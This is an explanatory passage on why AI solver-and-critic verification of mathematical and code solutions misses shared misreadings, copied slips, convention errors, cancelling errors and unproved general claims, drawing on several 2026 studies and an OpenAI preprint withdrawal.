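Now suppose the problem mentions only "the return of five boxes". If the shop returned them to its supplier, it has 32 boxes and 1,536 pens. If customers returned them to the shop, it has 42 boxes and 2,016 pens. A solver and a critic that both assume the first meaning will agree on 1,536, even if whoever wrote the problem meant the second. Code doesn't help, because both programs multiply 32 by 48.

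In the earlier calculation of what agreement is worth, such cases raise *s*, the chance that the critic repeats the solver's mistake. Repeating the check may not lower *s* much, because the critic reads the same misleading wording each time.

A false statement in the problem can also affect which tests a critic writes. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied this in programming tasks, where a model writes tests to help choose among candidate programs. When the prompt wrongly stated that the input list was sorted, the model included unsorted lists in a smaller share of its tests. This happened on both sets of tasks and with every model size in the study, and the effect was specific to the false statement about sorting.

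For example, a program that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list might simply return the first one. It fails on 3, 1, 2 but passes on any list sorted from smallest to largest, so a critic that tests only sorted lists will miss the error. The computer runs each test correctly, so rerunning the tests, even on a more reliable machine, would give the same results.

A critic can reduce this risk by writing at least one test that breaks each stated assumption, such as a test with an unsorted list here. Interpretations that both models make implicitly are harder to test.

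*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of AI tools for research in economic theory, has the same limit. It uses OpenAI's Codex to attack proposed results, and its author warns that a flawed lemma (an intermediate result) would go undetected if both the proposing model and Codex accepted it. Surviving the attacks made so far is evidence that a claim is right, but not proof.

No known automatic check reliably catches a misreading that solver and critic share. A critic from a different model family may read the problem differently, although even dissimilar models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. Asking the critic to list every plausible reading before it calculates might expose the ambiguity about the boxes, but someone who knows what the question means may still have to choose the right one.

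### A slip copied into the checking program

A program written from the solution can contain the slip it is supposed to find. Suppose the solution splits the multiplication of 37 by 48 into two parts, 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 286. The second should be 296. A critic might write this:

```
first = 1480
second = 286
print(first + second == 1766)
```

The program prints "True", but it has checked only the addition. The critic copied both products from the solution, so the computer never multiplied 37 by 8.

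T3RL's instruction to recompute from the problem gives some protection against this. Even so, Liao and colleagues found that only about 39% of the solutions its 1.5-billion-parameter critic confirmed were correct. But when most of a solver's attempts are wrong, a solution with a 39% chance of being right can still be much more likely to be correct than an unconfirmed one, and training on the critic's verdicts did improve the solver.

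The code checks changed the answer that won the vote on 12.9% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 5.4% of those in AIME 2024, the hardest of the three collections, although wrong majorities became much more common as problems got harder. Many wrong answers therefore survived on the problems where the solver most needed a check. The figures don't show whether the critic had copied the solver's numbers, shared its misunderstanding or failed to write a working program.

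SelfCheck hides the result of a step before recomputing it, which prevents direct copying. A scan could also extract every number from the checking program, much as *Verification Trap* automatically extracted the inputs from the model's tests to count unsorted lists. Any extracted number that appears in the solution but not in the problem, such as 286, would then need a calculation to support it.

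Another test is to change the solution and ask for the program again. If someone replaces 286 with 276 and 1,766 with 1,756, a program based on the problem will still calculate 1,776, while one that copies the solution will accept the new error too. This would double the computation needed for the check, so it may be more useful for testing a critic before use than for checking every solution.

### A wrong convention or definition

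Many formulas depend on a convention. In physics, W can stand for the work a gas does or the work its surroundings do on it. If the gas absorbs heat Q, its energy changes by Q − W under the first convention and Q + W under the second.

Suppose a gas absorbs 50 joules of heat and does 20 joules of work by pushing a piston, so its energy rises by 30 joules. A solution gets 70 if it takes the formula Q + W from a textbook that defines W as work done on the gas, but sets W = 20 as in a textbook that defines W as work done by the gas. The addition is correct and the formula appears in respectable textbooks, so a critic that checks them separately can miss the error.

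The best check is to try a case with a known answer. If the gas absorbs no heat and does 20 joules of work, it must lose 20 joules of energy, but the solution's version of the formula gives a gain of 20 joules.

Differences in convention also cause false alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* lists them among the unfounded objections that Codex raised, along with demands for unnecessary generality. A person who has rejected several objections about convention may then reject a valid one without looking closely.

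The reference that a critic relies on can also use a wrong convention. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an effort to rebuild old software with AI coding agents. While constructing and auditing their tests, the researchers found 28 defects in them. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work.

In one case, the reference program counted a delay in *scans* differently from the worked example in its own specification. The calibration had compared the program's answers with answers it had generated itself, so they always agreed. The error was found only when three language models produced identical logs that were one scan earlier than the reference.

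When three models give the same answer and the reference disagrees, that is a good reason to examine the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, because the models may share a mistake. In the case above, running the reference program on the specification's worked example would have exposed the discrepancy without any models.

Formal proofs depend on definitions in the same way. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined two collections of Lean problems in which a system has to prove that a program meets a formal specification. AI provers found 23 faulty entries, 17 in a collection called CLEVER and six in one called VERINA. The corrections were of four kinds:

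| Fault | Entries |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic in the specification | 9 |
| Bug in the program | 6 |
| Missing precondition | 5 |
| Off-by-one or boundary error | 3 |

A missing precondition might be that a list must contain at least one number before a program can return the largest.

The prover Aristotle found faults by trying to disprove the required statement. Another prover, Claude Code, pointed them out in its written replies and sometimes proposed a correction unprompted. Claude Code later supplied corrections for all 23 entries, and the most successful prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, proved 20 of the corrected statements.

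Trying to prove the opposite works when the faulty statement is false, but not when it is true but too weak. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept the proof. To catch this, someone has to compare the specification with the original intention, or test whether obviously useless programs also satisfy it.

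### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, is in algebraic geometry.

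The argument reportedly used the wrong sign, +1 where the manuscript's own convention gives −1, so a count that a cited theorem requires to be zero was not zero.

A simpler example shows how such an error could survive recomputation. Suppose a theorem applies only when three terms add up to zero, and a manuscript gives the sum as 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the manuscript's definitions make the first term −1, the correct sum is −2 and the theorem doesn't apply. A critic that recomputes 1 + 1 − 2 gets zero again. To catch the error, it has to derive the first term's sign from the definitions before adding.

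It is not clear who found the error in OpenAI's manuscript. The manuscript was withdrawn within a day of publication, so an outside mathematician may have noticed the error, but OpenAI could also have found it through its own checks. It is also unclear which checks the three manuscripts had passed before release.

OpenAI had warned in the collection's repository notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". The withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof, because Lean would have rejected the invalid argument. A manuscript with a Lean proof could still have contained the error if the proof used different definitions or assumed the faulty step.

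OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

The three withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of the model's error rate, because it includes only errors that somebody found within a day and OpenAI could not repair. It also counts one error three times, since two of the manuscripts depend on a faulty construction in the third. A critic that reviewed either of those two alone would probably have assumed the construction was correct and checked only what followed from it. A list of which manuscripts rely on which results makes it possible to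 find every manuscript affected when a result fails.

### Two errors that cancel

A solution to the original pens problem might calculate 37 × 40 = 1,490, which is 10 too high, and 37 × 8 = 286, which is 10 too low. The errors cancel, so the sum is 1,776, the right answer. A critic that re-solves the problem and compares answers will approve the solution, although two of its three calculations are wrong.

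This does no harm to someone who only wants to know the number of pens. It matters if another part of the solution uses 1,490, if a teacher wants to know whether a student can multiply, or if a developer uses the solution to train a model. Rewarding the final answer would also reinforce both slips.

Recomputing each line catches this pair, but not every error with a correct result. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be right, so even a critic that evaluates 16/64 = 1/4 exactly will find no error. The method is still wrong, because it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. To find the error, the critic has to read the reason given for the step and try it on another example.

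No published count of cancelling errors appears to exist. *From Proof to Program* provides related evidence that correct answers can hide poor reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues manually audited solutions that automatic measures had flagged as high risk, and found that about 55% used computation in place of necessary reasoning. These solutions skipped steps, which is a different fault from making two errors that cancel, and the 55% applies only to the high-risk solutions they audited.

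### Steps with nothing to evaluate

Some steps are claims about infinitely many cases. Suppose a solution includes the claim that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … stays below 10 however many terms it has. A program that adds the first 10,000 terms gets about 9.79, which seems to support the claim. But the sum passes 10 at the 12,367th term and has no upper limit.

An argument can settle the matter without calculating the sum. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight and so on. Adding enough of these groups takes the sum past any number. A critic has to find or follow an argument of this kind, because no finite number of additions can prove that a sum stays below a limit forever.

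Other steps introduce an object, for example "let *n* be the largest number with this property". The critic then has to establish that a largest number exists before there is any value to recompute.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues studied how a code interpreter affects reasoning on problems where calculation helps but isn't enough. In one example, a model without code derived the minimum of an expression step by step. With code, the same model found the right minimum by numerical search but didn't prove that no smaller value was possible. The researchers call this pattern *tool-induced myopia*. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count if the solution also gives the necessary derivation.

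They collected 1,679 competition problems of this kind and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without code. For problems with correct final answers only, GPT-5 then compared the reasoning in each model's two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Correct answers without code | Correct answers with code | Judge preferred reasoning without code |
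|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

On average, code improved the answers, but the judge slightly preferred the reasoning without it. The judge preferred the reasoning with code only for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most.

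The other measures are less favourable to code. All seven models left out more of the reference solution's steps when they could run code, though the average rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%. A solution can also omit those steps because it takes a different valid route. The judge's preference for reasoning without code generally grew with the number of times the model had run code. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this trend, even though harder problems may need more code, because the judge compared two solutions to the same problem.

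These models were solving problems, but a critic with an interpreter could make the same substitution when checking a solution, by testing a claim on many cases and then approving it as if it had been proved. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a similar weakness in its numerical checks, which ran simulations with a single *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. A claim that happened to hold for that seed would pass. Using more seeds makes an accidental pass less likely, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

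Instructions and training can reduce the problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues prompted models to treat code as an aid to reasoning, and also trained a model to prefer solutions that used code that way. The trained model reasoned better than the version that had code but not this training, and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher. A comparable instruction for a critic would be to record whether it has proved a general claim or only tested examples.

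A formal proof in Lean can check a bound or a construction if someone can translate it faithfully into Lean. Logic solvers can also check some steps that contain no numbers. Liao and colleagues used a logic solver on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are different types.

The critic treats A and B as variables that are true for a knight and false for a knave. The first statement becomes A = not B, and the second becomes B = (A or B, but not both). The solver finds that A is a knave and B is a knight. On puzzles like this, training with such checks raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on majority votes alone lowered it to 48.6%.

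The solver removes errors in the deduction, but the critic still has to translate the two statements correctly. An abstract argument that nobody has formalized has no known mechanical check, so the verdict depends on how well the critic or a person can follow the proof.

### A correct output that the critic misreads or overrules

The last opportunity for error comes when the critic interprets the program's output. A program prints 1776, and the critic reports that this matches the solution's 1,766. Or the program prints "False", but the critic finds the solution's explanation convincing and decides that the program must have a bug. Sometimes the program does have a bug, so requiring the critic to always accept its output would also cause mistakes.

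No published study appears to count how often critics misread or overrule correct tool outputs. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) comes closest. It tested models on predicting what a piece of code would do. Computation errors were the most common failure, and giving the models tools corrected 58% of them. The study attributes the remaining errors, roughly 40%, to more complex reasoning problems that tools alone did not fix, so that figure is not an estimate of how often a model ignores a correct result.

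The simplest protection is to have the program compare the two values and pass on the result without interpretation, as the T1 filter does. This prevents the critic from confusing 1776 with 1,766. But it also leaves a faulty comparison uncorrected, as in T1's false alarm over 3√3/4. Kang and colleagues recommend SymPy's `Eq` instead of `==` for comparing formulas, although `Eq` can leave a comparison undecided.

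*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used programs built only to compare answers and found that their reliability varied by 41 percentage points. Most of the variation came from how they handled spaces in the text, not how they interpreted the mathematics. At least one program also accepted wrong answers because of the size of the number. It did so every time the conditions occurred, so rerunning it would not have exposed the error.

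The rule for passing a test can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* warns against percentage tolerances for tests in which any failure proves an error. For example, if the two sides of an identity match at only 99 of 100 test values, the identity is false, but a rule that requires 99% agreement would accept it.

Developers could measure how often critics misread or overrule program outputs without collecting new human labels for every step. They would save each program's output with the critic's verdict and look for conflicts. A person would then need to check only those conflicts to see whether the program had a bug or the critic had rejected a correct result.
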